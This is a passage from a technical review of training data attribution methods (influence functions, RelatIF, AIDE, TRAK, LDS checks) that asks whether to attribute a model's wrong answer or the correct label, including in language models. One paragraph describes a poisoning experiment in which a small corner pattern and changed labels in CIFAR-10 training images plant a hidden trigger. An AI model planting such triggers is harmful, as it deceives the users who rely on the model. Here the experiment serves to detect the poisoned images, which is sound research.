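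RelatIF's lists are more varied by these numbers, but varied examples are not necessarily relevant. Picking five training images at random for each test image would give about 31,600 distinct images, more than RelatIF does.

A retraining experiment by Barshan and colleagues is better evidence. They trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits and, for each of 100 test images, removed the strongest proponent and retrained. The test loss rose by an average of 0.0106 when influence functions chose the example, about 0.0085 when RelatIF did, and 0.0048 when they removed the nearest neighbour instead. The difference between influence functions and RelatIF was well within the margin of error, but the example chosen by RelatIF changed the losses on the training set only about a tenth as much. RelatIF thus found examples that mattered for the particular test image but had little effect on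 the rest of the model.

### Normalising does not choose the label

Both versions of RelatIF divide a training example's influence score by a positive number that depends on the example and the model. This number is the same for the true-label and predicted-label losses. Because it is positive, the division can reorder a list of examples but can't turn a proponent into an opponent.

For the five training images, suppose all the features have length 1 and leave out the Hessian. Both versions then divide by the length of the training image's residual:

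| Training image | Length of residual | True-label loss, normalised | Predicted-label loss, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary cat | 0.37 | 0.91 | −0.43 |
| B, ordinary dog | 0.24 | −0.73 | 0.49 |
| C, cat mislabelled "dog" | 1.07 | −0.90 | 0.51 |
| D, fox taken for a cat | 0.79 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| E, fox taken for a dog | 0.79 | 0.22 | −0.29 |

After normalisation, the ordinary dog almost ties with the mislabelled cat as a proponent for "dog", whereas before it had less than a quarter of the mislabelled cat's score. But the ordinary dog is still an opponent for the loss on "cat". Using the true-label loss to explain the answer "dog" would give the wrong list with or without normalisation. The two normalised lists are in exactly opposite orders here only by coincidence. A training image that opposes both labels, such as the fox to which the model gave equal probabilities for cat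 and dog, would still oppose both after normalisation.

Tailor and colleagues examine normalising in a model with a single output, where the gradient of the loss is the residual times the gradient of the output. Dividing the score by the self-influence terms cancels the sizes of the residuals but leaves their signs, because the square root of a squared residual is its absolute value. The signs depend on the labels, so Tailor and colleagues are not strictly right to conclude that the residuals cancel and the score doesn't depend on the labels. A mislabelled example gets the same score as it would with the correct label, but with the sign reversed. This helps to explain why such examples no longer dominate RelatIF's lists. It also means that switching from the true label to the predicted one still reverses the list.

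Sometimes an unusual training example is the best explanation. Nematov and colleagues added 110 French messages to a spam dataset that had none, labelling 88 as spam and 22 as legitimate. A good explanation for a French test message should include French messages with each label. With influence functions, French spam made up 93% of the supporting examples and legitimate French messages 91% of the opposing ones. With RelatIF, the shares were 59% and 25%, because the conflicting labels gave the French messages high losses. Barshan and colleagues, who introduced RelatIF, say that high-loss examples may be useful for debugging a model and that a data scientist may want to see the examples from both methods.

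### Four groups of examples for three purposes

AIDE, the method that Nematov and colleagues propose, deals with outliers differently. It keeps training examples whose influence is exceptionally strong, then picks a few by balancing the strength of their influence, their similarity to the test example and their variety. An outlier can still appear if it resembles the test example. AIDE also sorts the examples into four groups:

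| Group | Influence | Label | What the examples suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | positive | same | Inputs like this get the same answer |
| Support by contrast | positive | different | An input with the other answer would look like this |
| Oppose | negative | different | The input looks like these, so the other answer may be right |
| Oppose by contrast | negative | same | The input does not look like other members of its class |

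AIDE shows different groups depending on the user's purpose. To interpret a correct prediction, it shows the two supporting groups. To clarify an ambiguous one, it shows "support" and "oppose" so that the user can compare the case for each label. To investigate a wrong prediction, it shows all four groups.

The names of the groups obscure the ambiguity noted earlier. Nematov and colleagues write about supporting the prediction but measure influence on the loss for the actual class. They also describe the "same label" once as the predicted class and once as the test example's label. These differences matter only when the model is wrong, because the choice of label then changes which group an example belongs to.

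In their example, the model called a picture of a fish a dog. A training picture of a dog that pushed the model towards "dog" has negative influence on the loss for "fish". If influence is measured for the actual class and labels are compared with that class, the training picture belongs to "oppose". If the prediction is used for both, it belongs to "support". The two "by contrast" groups swap in the same way. With two classes, the reversal lemma of Nematov and colleagues guarantees that the candidates for each pair of groups change places. A mixed reading, which measures influence for the actual class but compares labels with the prediction, would put the training picture in "oppose by contrast".

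Nematov and colleagues' discussion of the misclassified fish is consistent with using the predicted label as the target. They report that people appear in the "support" and "oppose" pictures, and suggest that the model associates people with dogs. They also advise checking the supporters of a wrong prediction for bad labels and expect the opposers to be sound, which makes sense only if the supporters favour the wrong answer. Anyone who implements AIDE to explain errors should therefore use the predicted label for both influence and group membership. The evidence for the association between people and dogs is weak. Nematov and colleagues found other misclassified fish in pictures with people, but did not report how often the model classified such pictures correctly, or retrain it on more of them.

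Thirty-three unpaid volunteers, ranging from master's students to professors, evaluated AIDE. Three described themselves as experts in machine learning, 13 as advanced, 12 as intermediate and 5 as beginners. They saw explanations of a correct, a wrong and an ambiguous prediction and rated them on a five-point scale. According to the tables of individual answers, 31 of the 33 agreed that the explanation helped them understand the correct prediction, 26 said the same of the wrong one and 24 of the ambiguous one. Thirty-two said that the use of contrast improved their understanding, and one was neutral.

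The study by Nematov and colleagues had no control group. They left out other methods because participants might have guessed which one the researchers preferred, but participants who see only one method can also guess that the researchers hope for good ratings. The study measured whether people felt that they understood the model, not whether they could predict its behaviour or detect its errors.

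To choose among AIDE's three purposes, a user must also already have some idea whether the prediction is right. A user who believes a wrong prediction would choose the display for correct predictions and see only the supporting groups, not the examples that might have revealed the error.

### Attributing uncertainty instead of an answer

The predicted-label loss already works without a true label. Tailor and colleagues go further and propose a target that does not refer to any label. They score a group of training examples $S$ by how much less certain the model would be about its output for a test input if the group were missing:

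$$\text{information loss}(S) = \mathcal{H}[f_* \mid \mathcal{D}\setminus S] - \mathcal{H}[f_* \mid \mathcal{D}]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, $f_*$ is the output for the test input, and $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An ordinary trained network gives one fixed output with no such uncertainty, so Tailor and colleagues approximate the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each output a variance. In this approximation, two inputs are similar if changing the parameters affects their outputs in similar ways.

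The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance, so the score is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the variance without the group to the variance with it. If removing 20 training images raises the variance from 0.10 to 0.15, the group's score is $\tfrac12\ln 1.5 = 0.20$. The variance depends on the inputs, the trained network's gradients and an assumed noise level. The calculation does not use the labels directly, though they helped shape the network during training.

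When the target is the model's uncertainty, the training examples with the highest scores are those that reduced it most. This target could help show whether a wrong answer came from a lack of data. If the model is very uncertain about a photograph and no group of training images reduced that uncertainty much, the model probably saw few relevant images.

The entropy target can't tell a user why the model answered "dog", because its scores have no useful sign and so don't show which answer a training example favoured. The model represents the ordinary cat A and the mislabelled cat C identically, and only their labels differ, so they would get the same score. A hundred similar cats mislabelled "dog" could make the model certain and wrong, but they would get the same scores if their labels were correct.

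In a classifier with several classes, the implementation can again require choosing a class. Tailor and colleagues needed a single output for their calculations, and in two of their experiments they used the score of the test example's true class. Without a true label, one could use the predicted class's score instead, but the target would then be uncertainty about that particular score.

In one of these experiments, Tailor and colleagues deliberately induced errors by adding a small pattern to the corner of some CIFAR-10 training images and changing their labels. The model learned, for example, to call a cat with the pattern a deer. For each altered test image, 50 training images had caused the error. The top 50 images by information loss included nearly all of them, compared with 6% for an influence function. However, simply ranking images by the similarity of their internal features found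 98.5%, so the success may be due more to recognising the pattern than to measuring uncertainty.

The influence function's poor result is also hard to interpret. Its target was the log-odds of the "correct" class, and Tailor and colleagues don't specify whether this means cat or deer for an altered cat image. If it means cat, the altered training images should be opponents, and a search of the top proponents would miss them. But the influence function often ranked at least one of them near the top, which suggests that this ambiguity doesn't fully explain the poor result.

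### Can a good explanation make a wrong answer more convincing?

The predicted-label list presents evidence for the model's answer even when that answer is wrong, and similar-looking examples may then persuade the user to accept it. Researchers call this over-reliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's incorrect output or inappropriately leaving a decision to the system.

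In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) tested the effect in two experiments with 349 people in total. Participants saw handwritten digits with a classifier's answers and rated how correct each answer was, from 1 to 5. Some also saw the three nearest training images, such as zeros that looked like sixes when the classifier had labelled a 6 as a 0. The others saw three unrelated digits. Seeing the nearest images raised the average rating of wrong answers from 1.62 to 1.82 in one experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the other. It had no significant effect on ratings of correct answers or on trust in the system as a whole. The changes were small, and most participants evidently still recognised the errors, which is expected because people can read the digits themselves.

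Errors are harder to detect in unfamiliar material. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English speakers familiar digits and digits from the Kannada script of southern India, each with three training examples. The participants identified 77% of the errors on familiar digits but only 43% on Kannada ones. Yet they rated the examples for the Kannada errors slightly more helpful (3.71 out of 5, compared with 3.49). Since everyone saw examples, the study can't show whether the examples made the Kannada errors harder or easier to notice. It does show that users' opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helped them, which is another reason for caution about AIDE's ratings.

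In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) randomly assigned 274 participants to receive AI advice alone or with an explanation that showed important features, examples or both. None of the explanations led to better reliance than advice alone. Participants whose explanations contained examples relied more on wrong advice, even though these explanations seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret.

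Other results are less discouraging. In five studies described by Casolin and colleagues, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check. On this view, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the consequences of a mistake, so a few pictures that a user can compare quickly might help. Casolin and colleagues also cite an image-classification study by Humer and colleagues in which examples helped people identify incorrect advice.

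It is also unclear how much over-reliance harms decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations made people follow an AI's recommendations more often, even when the recommendations were wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analysed those results and found that people did rely on the AI too much, but that this was not the main reason their decisions were worse than they could have been. The AI in that experiment was about as accurate as the participants. Over-reliance would probably do more harm where the user is much more accurate than the model.

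These experiments are only indirect evidence about attribution. Where the method of choosing examples is reported, it is nearest neighbours, and no experiment compared a list of examples for the predicted label with a list for the true label. But the results cast doubt on one of the reasons for RelatIF. Barshan and colleagues object that unusual or misclassified training examples do not inspire confidence in the model, but this may be an advantage when the prediction is wrong.

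Showing evidence for more than one answer is a promising remedy. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked people to accept or reject a classifier's identification of a bird species. In earlier work by Taesiri and colleagues, users who saw examples only from the predicted species accepted 81.5% of the wrong identifications. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues instead showed one similar image from each of the five most probable species. In a study of 60 users, this raised accuracy from 54.55% to 64.58% without showing more images, though users were still wrong more than a third of the time.

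*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* tried a similar idea, explaining a second answer only when the AI was unsure of its first. The final decisions did not improve significantly, but there were signs that people became somewhat better at judging when to agree with the AI.

Attribution can produce such a display without a true label by listing the proponents for each of the most probable classes. Barshan and colleagues give an example in which a network classified an image of a plane as a bird but also gave "plane" a high probability. They computed RelatIF lists for both labels and judged that the image looked more like the examples for "plane".

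For the cat photograph, the list for "dog" would contain the mislabelled cat C and the ordinary dog B, and the list for "cat" would contain the ordinary cat A and the fox E. If the app also showed the recorded labels, the user could see that the strongest evidence for "dog" was a picture of a cat.

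## How reliably can the scores for each target be computed and checked?

A list of training examples can be wrong even when it is based on the right target, because the scores are estimates calculated with limited precision. Some targets are harder to calculate than others when the model is confident. Researchers also tend to check scores for only one target, on test sets where the model is mostly right.

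### The size of the gradient

TracIn and influence-function scores grow in proportion to the target's gradient at the test example. For the last layer, the length of this gradient is the length of the test example's feature vector times the length of the vector of the target's derivatives with respect to the class scores. When the target is the loss on a label, the vector of derivatives is the residual from the worked example with its sign reversed.

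The table gives the vector's length for the cat photograph under two models. The unsure model assigns probabilities of 0.3 to cat, 0.6 to dog and 0.1 to fox. The confident model assigns 0.001, 0.998 and 0.001.

| Target | Unsure model | Confidently wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on "cat" (true label) | 0.93 | 1.41 |
| Loss on "dog" (predicted label) | 0.51 | 0.002 |
| Dog score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
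| Log-odds of "dog" | 1.27 | 1.22 |

The gradient of the predicted-label loss approaches zero as the model becomes certain of its answer, an effect called saturation. The true-label loss saturates only when the model is right. If the model is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most 0.5, so its entry in the residual is at least 0.5.

Dividing every score by a thousand leaves their order unchanged, so a small gradient doesn't by itself spoil a ranking. It causes problems when software rounds numbers, stops a calculation early or applies a fixed cut-off.

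### Scores that round to zero

In 2018, Yeh and colleagues computed influence functions for a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. For over 30% of the test images, every training image had a score of exactly zero, so there were no proponents or opponents. For more than 200 others in a random sample of 1,000, the largest score was between $10^{-40}$ and $10^{-28}$. They explain that influence scores can vanish where the loss is flat. In a toy classifier of two well-separated groups of points, every influence score was also zero, but representer values could still be used to identify points near the boundary.

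They do not say whether the test loss used the true or the predicted label. If it used the true label, the affected images should be ones the network classified correctly. If it used the predicted label, they could also include images it misclassified with high confidence.

Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, cannot store positive numbers below about $10^{-45}$. An influence score multiplies a test gradient by a training gradient, and both are tiny if the model fits both examples confidently. If each is around $10^{-23}$, their product is stored as zero.

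Rounding can also change a ranking before the scores reach zero. Suppose the model gives the photograph $3\times10^{-9}$ for cat, $10^{-9}$ for fox and the rest for dog. In units of $10^{-9}$, the residual for "dog" is $(-3, 4, -1)$. For the predicted-label loss, the ordinary dog B then scores 1.2, and D, the fox that the model mistakes for a cat, scores 0.5. But single precision rounds the dog probability to exactly 1, so software that subtracts it from 1 gets a residual of $(-3, 0, -1)$. B's score falls to 0.4 and D's rises to 0.9, so D wrongly ranks above B.

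The log-odds avoids this problem. Its derivative with respect to the predicted class's own score is always 1, and with respect to a rival's score it is

$$-\frac{p_k}{1-p_q}$$

For each rival class, the derivative of the log-odds is minus that class's share of the probability not assigned to the predicted class. In the example the derivatives are $(-0.75, 1, -0.25)$, however small the remaining probability is. With exact arithmetic, the log-odds would rank the training examples in the same order as the predicted-label loss. The dog score also avoids saturation, since its derivative is 1 for dog and 0 for the other classes. With either target, the training gradient still shrinks when the model fits a training image confidently.

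Software also has to calculate the log-odds from the class scores instead of the rounded probability. A term in an appendix to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* adds up the exponentials of all the class scores, then subtracts the attributed class's exponential. Suppose the attributed class is dog, with a score of 20, and cat and fox each score 0. The exponential of 20 is about 485 million, and single-precision numbers of that size are 32 apart, so adding 2 for cat and fox changes nothing. The subtraction then gives zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. The formula in the TRAK software's documentation avoids this by leaving the attributed class out of the sum.

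Default settings can make saturation worse. According to TRAK's *API reference*, the software defaults to half precision, which cannot store positive numbers below about $6\times10^{-8}$. That is adequate for many log-odds gradients, but if a user switched to the predicted-label loss, a residual of $10^{-4}$ multiplied by a feature of $10^{-4}$ would give $10^{-8}$, which rounds to zero.

One of the influence-function methods in dattri, an open-source attribution library, improves its answer step by step and stops once the remaining error is shorter than $10^{-7}$, according to dattri's *Attributors* documentation. If the method starts from zero, as such solvers usually do, a target gradient shorter than $10^{-7}$ would stop it immediately, and every score would be zero.

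### The log-odds target in practice

TRAK replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters. With the log-odds as the output, training this approximation becomes a logistic regression, and statisticians have a good estimate of how leaving out one example affects a logistic regression. Park and colleagues compress the gradients with random projections, apply a simplified version of that estimate, and average over several models. Finally, they move every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set those closest to zero to exactly zero.

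If the target is the predicted-label loss, a score cut-off that suits uncertain predictions could remove every training example from the list for a confident prediction, because its scores tend to be smaller. Log-odds scores are more comparable between test examples, so a single cut-off is easier to justify.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* negates the log-odds, so its target falls as the correct class becomes more likely. It also scores the effect of removing a training example, whereas TRAK scores the effect of including it. These two differences cancel, so a positive score indicates a proponent in both.

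The paper gives no numbers to support its remark that some targets work better in practice. Saturation could be one reason. Another possible reason is that both methods rely on linear approximations, and the log-odds is often closer to linear. With two classes, the log-odds is the gap between the class scores, while the loss is a curved function of that gap.

Both papers use the log-odds of the correct class. If the model calls a cat a dog, their scores show which training examples made "cat" more or less likely, so good results are evidence that the scores explain the model's correctness. Explaining the answer "dog" would require putting "dog" in the formula in place of "cat" and testing the new scores separately.

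### Approximating the inverse Hessian

Computing an influence function also requires multiplying the target's gradient by the inverse Hessian, which is too large to compute directly for most networks. A common method approximates the product by repeated multiplication, but it converges slowly in directions where the training loss curves only slightly. With a step size of 1, 100 steps recover 63% of the correct answer in a direction with curvature 0.01, and 10% in a direction with curvature 0.001.

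EKFAC, a popular alternative, is faster because it treats the network's layers as independent, but this causes an error that more computation can't remove. The 2025 paper's method, ASTRA, uses EKFAC to speed up the repeated multiplication and usually settles within 200 steps. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using ASTRA and averaging over several models raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.25 to 0.6. In further experiments on images of handwritten digits and clothing, much of the accuracy came from the directions of low curvature.

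This calculation starts from the target's gradient, so its accuracy may vary with the target. The gradients for "cat" and "dog" may depend on the low-curvature directions to different degrees, so the same approximation could be accurate for one label and poor for the other.

### Checking scores by retraining

To calculate a leave-one-out correlation, researchers remove training examples one at a time, retrain, and compare the actual changes in the target with the estimated ones. Here is an example with invented results for the true-label loss:

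| Removed image | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary cat | +0.034 | +0.040 |
| B, ordinary dog | −0.018 | −0.030 |
| C, cat mislabelled "dog" | −0.096 | −0.080 |
| D, fox taken for a cat | −0.035 | −0.020 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.97. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order, is 0.80 because B and D change places.

For large networks, random variation in training usually hides the effect of a single example. Suppose removing A raises the loss by 0.002 on average, while the loss varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Measuring the effect with a standard error of 0.001 would take 20,000 runs with A and 20,000 without it. *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?*, a guide from the quanda library for evaluating attribution methods, warns that noise dominates leave-one-out results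 in practical deep learning.

Park and colleagues therefore proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests the effect of removing many examples at once. They train models on random subsets of the training set and record the target for each subset. The attribution method predicts each subset's target by adding up the scores of its examples. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the recorded values.

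With only the images A, B, C and D in the training set, there are six possible halves. The table adds up their scores from the worked example and gives invented probabilities from one model trained on each half:

| Half | Sum of scores for "cat" | Retrained probability of "cat" | Sum of scores for "dog" | Retrained probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.16 | 0.50 | −0.04 | 0.40 |
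| A, D | −0.01 | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.30 |
| B, D | −0.53 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| A, C | −0.62 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| B, C | −1.14 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| C, D | −1.31 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

A higher sum should mean a lower loss and so a higher probability. For "cat", the order is right except that the pairs (B, D) and (A, C) are swapped, which gives an LDS of 0.94. For "dog", the order is right and the LDS is 1.

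### What a high correlation leaves untested

Each LDS in the example tests the scores for one label. If rounding had turned every score for "dog" into zero, the "dog" scores would have no order to compare, but the LDS for "cat" would still be 0.94. A leave-one-out correlation also tests the scores for only one label. Koh and Liang's comparison for a misclassified digit used the true-label loss, so it tested an explanation of the error rather than of the wrong answer.

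Scores computed for the wrong target can produce a high correlation. If we reverse the signs of the scores for "cat" and use them to predict the probability of "dog", the LDS is still 0.89. Someone who saw only this figure might conclude that the reversed scores explain the prediction, although they rank D ahead of B.

Most published figures are also averages over test sets. Park and colleagues average the LDS over 2,000 randomly chosen validation examples, and the ASTRA experiments typically use 100 test examples. These averages combine correct and incorrect predictions, so they can't show how well either method explains errors. Suppose a classifier gets 93% of its test examples right, and the LDS is 0.5 on those and zero on its errors. The average is then 0.465, close to the 0.5 it would be if the method worked equally well on errors. A sample of 100 would also contain only about seven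 errors.

Calculating the LDS separately for errors would require little extra training. Retraining takes the most computation, with 500 models per dataset in TRAK's procedure and 5,000 for CIFAR-10 in ASTRA's. Researchers can use the same models to test any label if they save each model's scores for every class. They would only need to add attribution scores for the predicted label, on enough misclassified examples to give a stable average.

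Even then, the LDS would not directly test the short list a user sees. It adds up scores over half the training set, so thousands of small scores can affect the result more than the top ten. Conversely, according to the ASTRA paper's appendix, one badly overestimated score can lower the LDS. A better test is to remove the list's top examples, retrain and measure the probability of the label the list is meant to explain.

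Other common tests avoid retraining for each test example but provide less evidence that the scores explain the intended target. One checks whether a method finds mislabelled training data, and another checks whether its scores change when random weights replace the trained ones. A method could pass both tests even if it computed scores for "cat" when the user had asked about "dog".

### What the software assumes

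The label and the quantity are separate settings in attribution software, and a default for either can decide the target without the user noticing.

quanda's *Quickstart* states the choice of label openly. The user can select the true or the predicted class, and the example code passes the class to which the model gives the highest score. However, the attribution method in that example ranks training images by the similarity of their internal features, so the ranking should be the same for either label. The choice would matter with TracIn.

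According to Captum's *Influential Examples* documentation, Captum's version of TracIn takes the label from the last item in the test batch. It applies the training loss to that label unless the user supplies a separate loss function for test examples. With an ordinary labelled test set, it therefore uses the true-label loss by default.

Captum's documentation suggests using the separate function to attribute the score of a fixed class, but this reverses the signs. Captum gives a positive score to images that lower the target, so if the function returns the dog score, the "proponents" will be the images that lowered it. Among the five training images, E, the fox that the model mistakes for a dog, would come first and the mislabelled cat C would come last. Returning the negative of the dog score corrects this.

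TRAK's documentation describes its default target as the log-odds of the correct class, but the code uses whatever label comes with each image. To explain a wrong prediction, the user can replace the test image's label with the predicted one when computing its scores. The training images must keep their recorded labels.

In the dattri library, the target function is optional and defaults to the training loss. The introductory example in its repository supplies only a loss function and a test set of labelled handwritten digits, so it attributes the loss on the true label. The library's version of TRAK also takes a function that returns the probability of the correct label, which again comes from the data.

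| Software | Source of the label | Default quantity | How to explain the answer "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| quanda | The user passes it | Depends on the method | Pass "dog" |
| Captum (TracIn) | Test batch | Training loss | Put "dog" in the test batch |
| TRAK (image classification) | Test batch | Log-odds | Put "dog" in the test batch |
| dattri | Test data | Training loss | Put "dog" in the test data |

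A quick way to check a setup is to score the training examples twice for one misclassified test example, once with the predicted label and once with the true label. Unless the method ignores labels, the two rankings of training examples should differ, and for a two-class model at a single checkpoint they should be exactly reversed. A training example that has the predicted label and closely resembles the test example should usually be a proponent for that label.

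### Keeping the label fixed

TracIn uses several checkpoints, which may disagree about the photograph. Suppose an early checkpoint gives it 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and the final model gives it 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. For simplicity, let the mislabelled cat C have the residual $(-0.7, 0.8, -0.1)$ both times. These are its scores with equal learning rates:

| Choice of label | Early checkpoint | Final model | Total |
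|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" at both | 0.99 | 0.54 | 1.53 |
| Each checkpoint's own prediction | −0.51 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Using each checkpoint's own prediction as the label adds a score for "cat" to a score for "dog", so C's total is almost zero even though C contributed strongly to the answer "dog". The label should therefore come from the final model, whose answer the user received, and stay the same at every checkpoint. In Captum, putting that label in the test batch keeps it fixed. A custom loss function that looks up the most probable class each time it runs would cause the mistake shown in the second row.

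The label used to compute the loss also has to stay fixed when researchers retrain a model to check attribution scores. If the original model gives the photograph 0.3 for cat and 0.6 for dog, and a model trained without C gives it 0.6 for cat and 0.3 for dog, removing C has corrected the error. But the loss on each model's own prediction is 0.51 both times, so C would appear to have had no effect. If the label stays fixed at "dog", the loss rises from 0.51 to 1.20, which shows the effect of removing C.

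### When another training run gives a different answer

Training usually starts from random parameters and shows the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data may produce different outputs for the photograph. Park and colleagues point out that the training data can't explain this difference, and they average over several models to reduce the effect of the randomness. In the ASTRA experiments, averaging often raised the LDS from about 0.5 to 0.6.

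Averaging changes what the scores explain. An average describes how the data tend to affect models trained in this way, but a user who received the answer "dog" is asking about one model. The average can differ a lot from that model's scores if the error is rare. In that case, the average for the predicted-label loss mostly reflects the models that did not make the error, since a model certain of "cat" has a gradient of about 1.41 for the loss on "dog", while one certain of "dog" has a gradient near zero. The true-label loss gives most weight to the models that did make the error, and the log-odds weights the two groups more equally.

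An explanation of one model's answer should use scores computed from that model. TracIn and the method of Ilyas and Engstrom both hold the random choices of one training run fixed and estimate the effect of the training data under those conditions. The resulting explanation can be accurate for that model but a poor predictor of what a model from another run will do.

Retraining the model on the same data shows how much an error depends on chance. If 18 of 20 runs call the photograph a dog, the error is a stable result of the data and the training method, and averaged scores are a reasonable way to explain it. If only 2 of 20 do, the error depended heavily on chance. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, since 2 errors in 20 are compatible with a true error rate from about 1% to 32%.

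## Should a language model's wrong answer be attributed, or the right answer it failed to give?

Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney". The reference answer, which is the one recorded in the test set, is "Canberra". "Sydney" corresponds to the predicted label and "Canberra" to the true label. The two attribution targets are the log-probabilities of these answers, and a proponent of either answer is a training document that makes that answer more likely.

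### One question and two answers

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Choosing each token is a classification with tens of thousands of classes, one for each token in the model's vocabulary, so the earlier formulas apply to the token scores.

This example treats "Sydney" and "Canberra" as single tokens. The model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.3. The table shows four training documents with invented effects on the token scores. As before, a document's attribution score for an answer is its effect on that answer's score minus its probability-weighted average effect on all token scores.

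| Training document | Effect on token scores (Sydney, Canberra, all others) | Score for "Sydney" | Score for "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that Canberra is Australia's capital | (−0.3, 0.8, −0.1) | −0.28 | 0.82 |
| Wrongly calls Sydney Australia's capital | (0.8, −0.2, −0.1) | 0.47 | −0.53 |
| States that Sydney is the capital of New South Wales | (0.5, 0, −0.1) | 0.28 | −0.22 |
| Lists the capitals of other countries | (0.3, 0.3, −0.6) | 0.27 | 0.27 |

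Attributing the wrong answer, "Sydney", ranks the false document first and the document about New South Wales second, though the second document is true and should stay in the training set. Attributing the right answer, "Canberra", retrieves the document that states the correct fact.

The list of other capitals is a proponent of both answers, because the model learned from it to answer such questions with the name of a city. For "Sydney", it scores almost the same as the document about New South Wales, although it did not make the model prefer Sydney to Canberra.

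### What changes from classification

Most answers contain several tokens. The log-probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$\log p(y\mid x) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

A document's score for the whole answer is a sum over tokens. If the model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the first five words would be the same in a correct answer. Documents that taught the model this phrasing may outrank those that taught it about Sydney. To explain the factual error alone, one can attribute only the word "Sydney", given the words before it.

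Many wordings can also be correct. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" state the same fact, but they are different outputs, so the model splits probability between them. If $A$ is the set of acceptable answers, the target becomes $\log \sum_{y\in A} p(y\mid x)$. A document's score for this target is the average of its scores for the individual wordings, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the short wording has a probability of 0.05 and the long one 0.15, and a document scores 0.8 for the short wording and −0.1 for the long one. Its combined score is $0.25\times 0.8 - 0.75\times 0.1 = 0.125$, which makes it a proponent of the right answer, even though attributing only the long wording would make it an opponent.

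Nobody can list every acceptable wording of a long answer. In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) instead ask a person to correct the model's output with as few changes as possible, so the reference answer has nearly the same wording as the wrong one.

The model's answer may also be a random sample. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.55 and "Sydney" 0.40, it will answer "Sydney" in 40% of samples. Attributing its most probable output would explain the correct answer, "Canberra", instead of the error the user saw, so the target should be the text the user received. Attribution can help explain why "Sydney" had a 40% chance, but not why it was sampled this time.

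The benchmark *DATE-LM* removes many unstable errors by keeping only questions that the model answers the same way in five separate runs, whether with the true fact or the altered one. If a model gives the altered fact 80% of the time, it will do so in all five runs only about a third of the time.

### Whose text do studies attribute?

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, start from the model's own response. They used language models to help write 3,537 articles about invented subjects, then trained nine open models further on those articles. They asked each model questions about the articles and ranked the documents by how likely they were to support its response. A ranking counts as correct if its top ten include a valid version of the article that the question came from. Their best method, a ranker trained on examples of responses and their sources, was correct for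 52.2% of responses on average, compared with 37.3% for the best text-search method in each setting.

The methods thus attribute the answer the model gave, but they are scored on whether they find the source of the right answer. These answers differ when the model is wrong, and Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier do not describe removing wrong responses. Their data also include "anti-documents", copies of the articles with the relevant facts deleted or altered, which always count as incorrect sources. The models' training text appears to have included these copies. If a model repeated an altered fact, the anti-document would be the source of its error, but a method that found it would get no credit.

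A method can also find the right article by relying mostly on the question. For Llama-3.1-8B, a text-similarity search found the article for 3.7% of responses to plain questions when it used the response alone, and for 28.9% when it also used the question. The question is the same whether the model answers correctly or not, so these results provide little evidence about tracing wrong answers.

Another method in *DataDignity* comes closer to attributing the log-probability of the given answer. It estimates how much this log-probability would rise if a document's internal activations were mixed into the model's own. To save computation, the method leaves out the probability-weighted average over all tokens, so in effect it attributes the raw scores of the answer's tokens and ignores competing tokens. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier acknowledge that the omitted average can matter when competing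 tokens have substantial probability, as "Canberra" does in the example.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, attribute the text in the dataset rather than the model's own answer. They define the model's "prediction" as its cross-entropy loss on a test example. Their method, AirRep, trains a small text encoder to predict which sets of training examples will lower this loss the most. Its average linear datamodeling score was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient-based method. If a model answered "Sydney" to a test question whose recorded answer was "Canberra", AirRep's scores would estimate how much training examples lower the loss on "Canberra".

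However, the text in a dataset is not always a good answer. One of the four datasets that Sun and colleagues used includes responses labelled unsafe. For these, the loss on the recorded text measures how readily the model would produce a response its developers want it to avoid.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from text the model generated. They adjust the model to make this text more likely and, separately, less likely, then measure how the loss on each training example changes. They use the method to trace both facts and style, which is reasonable because a generated answer contains both.

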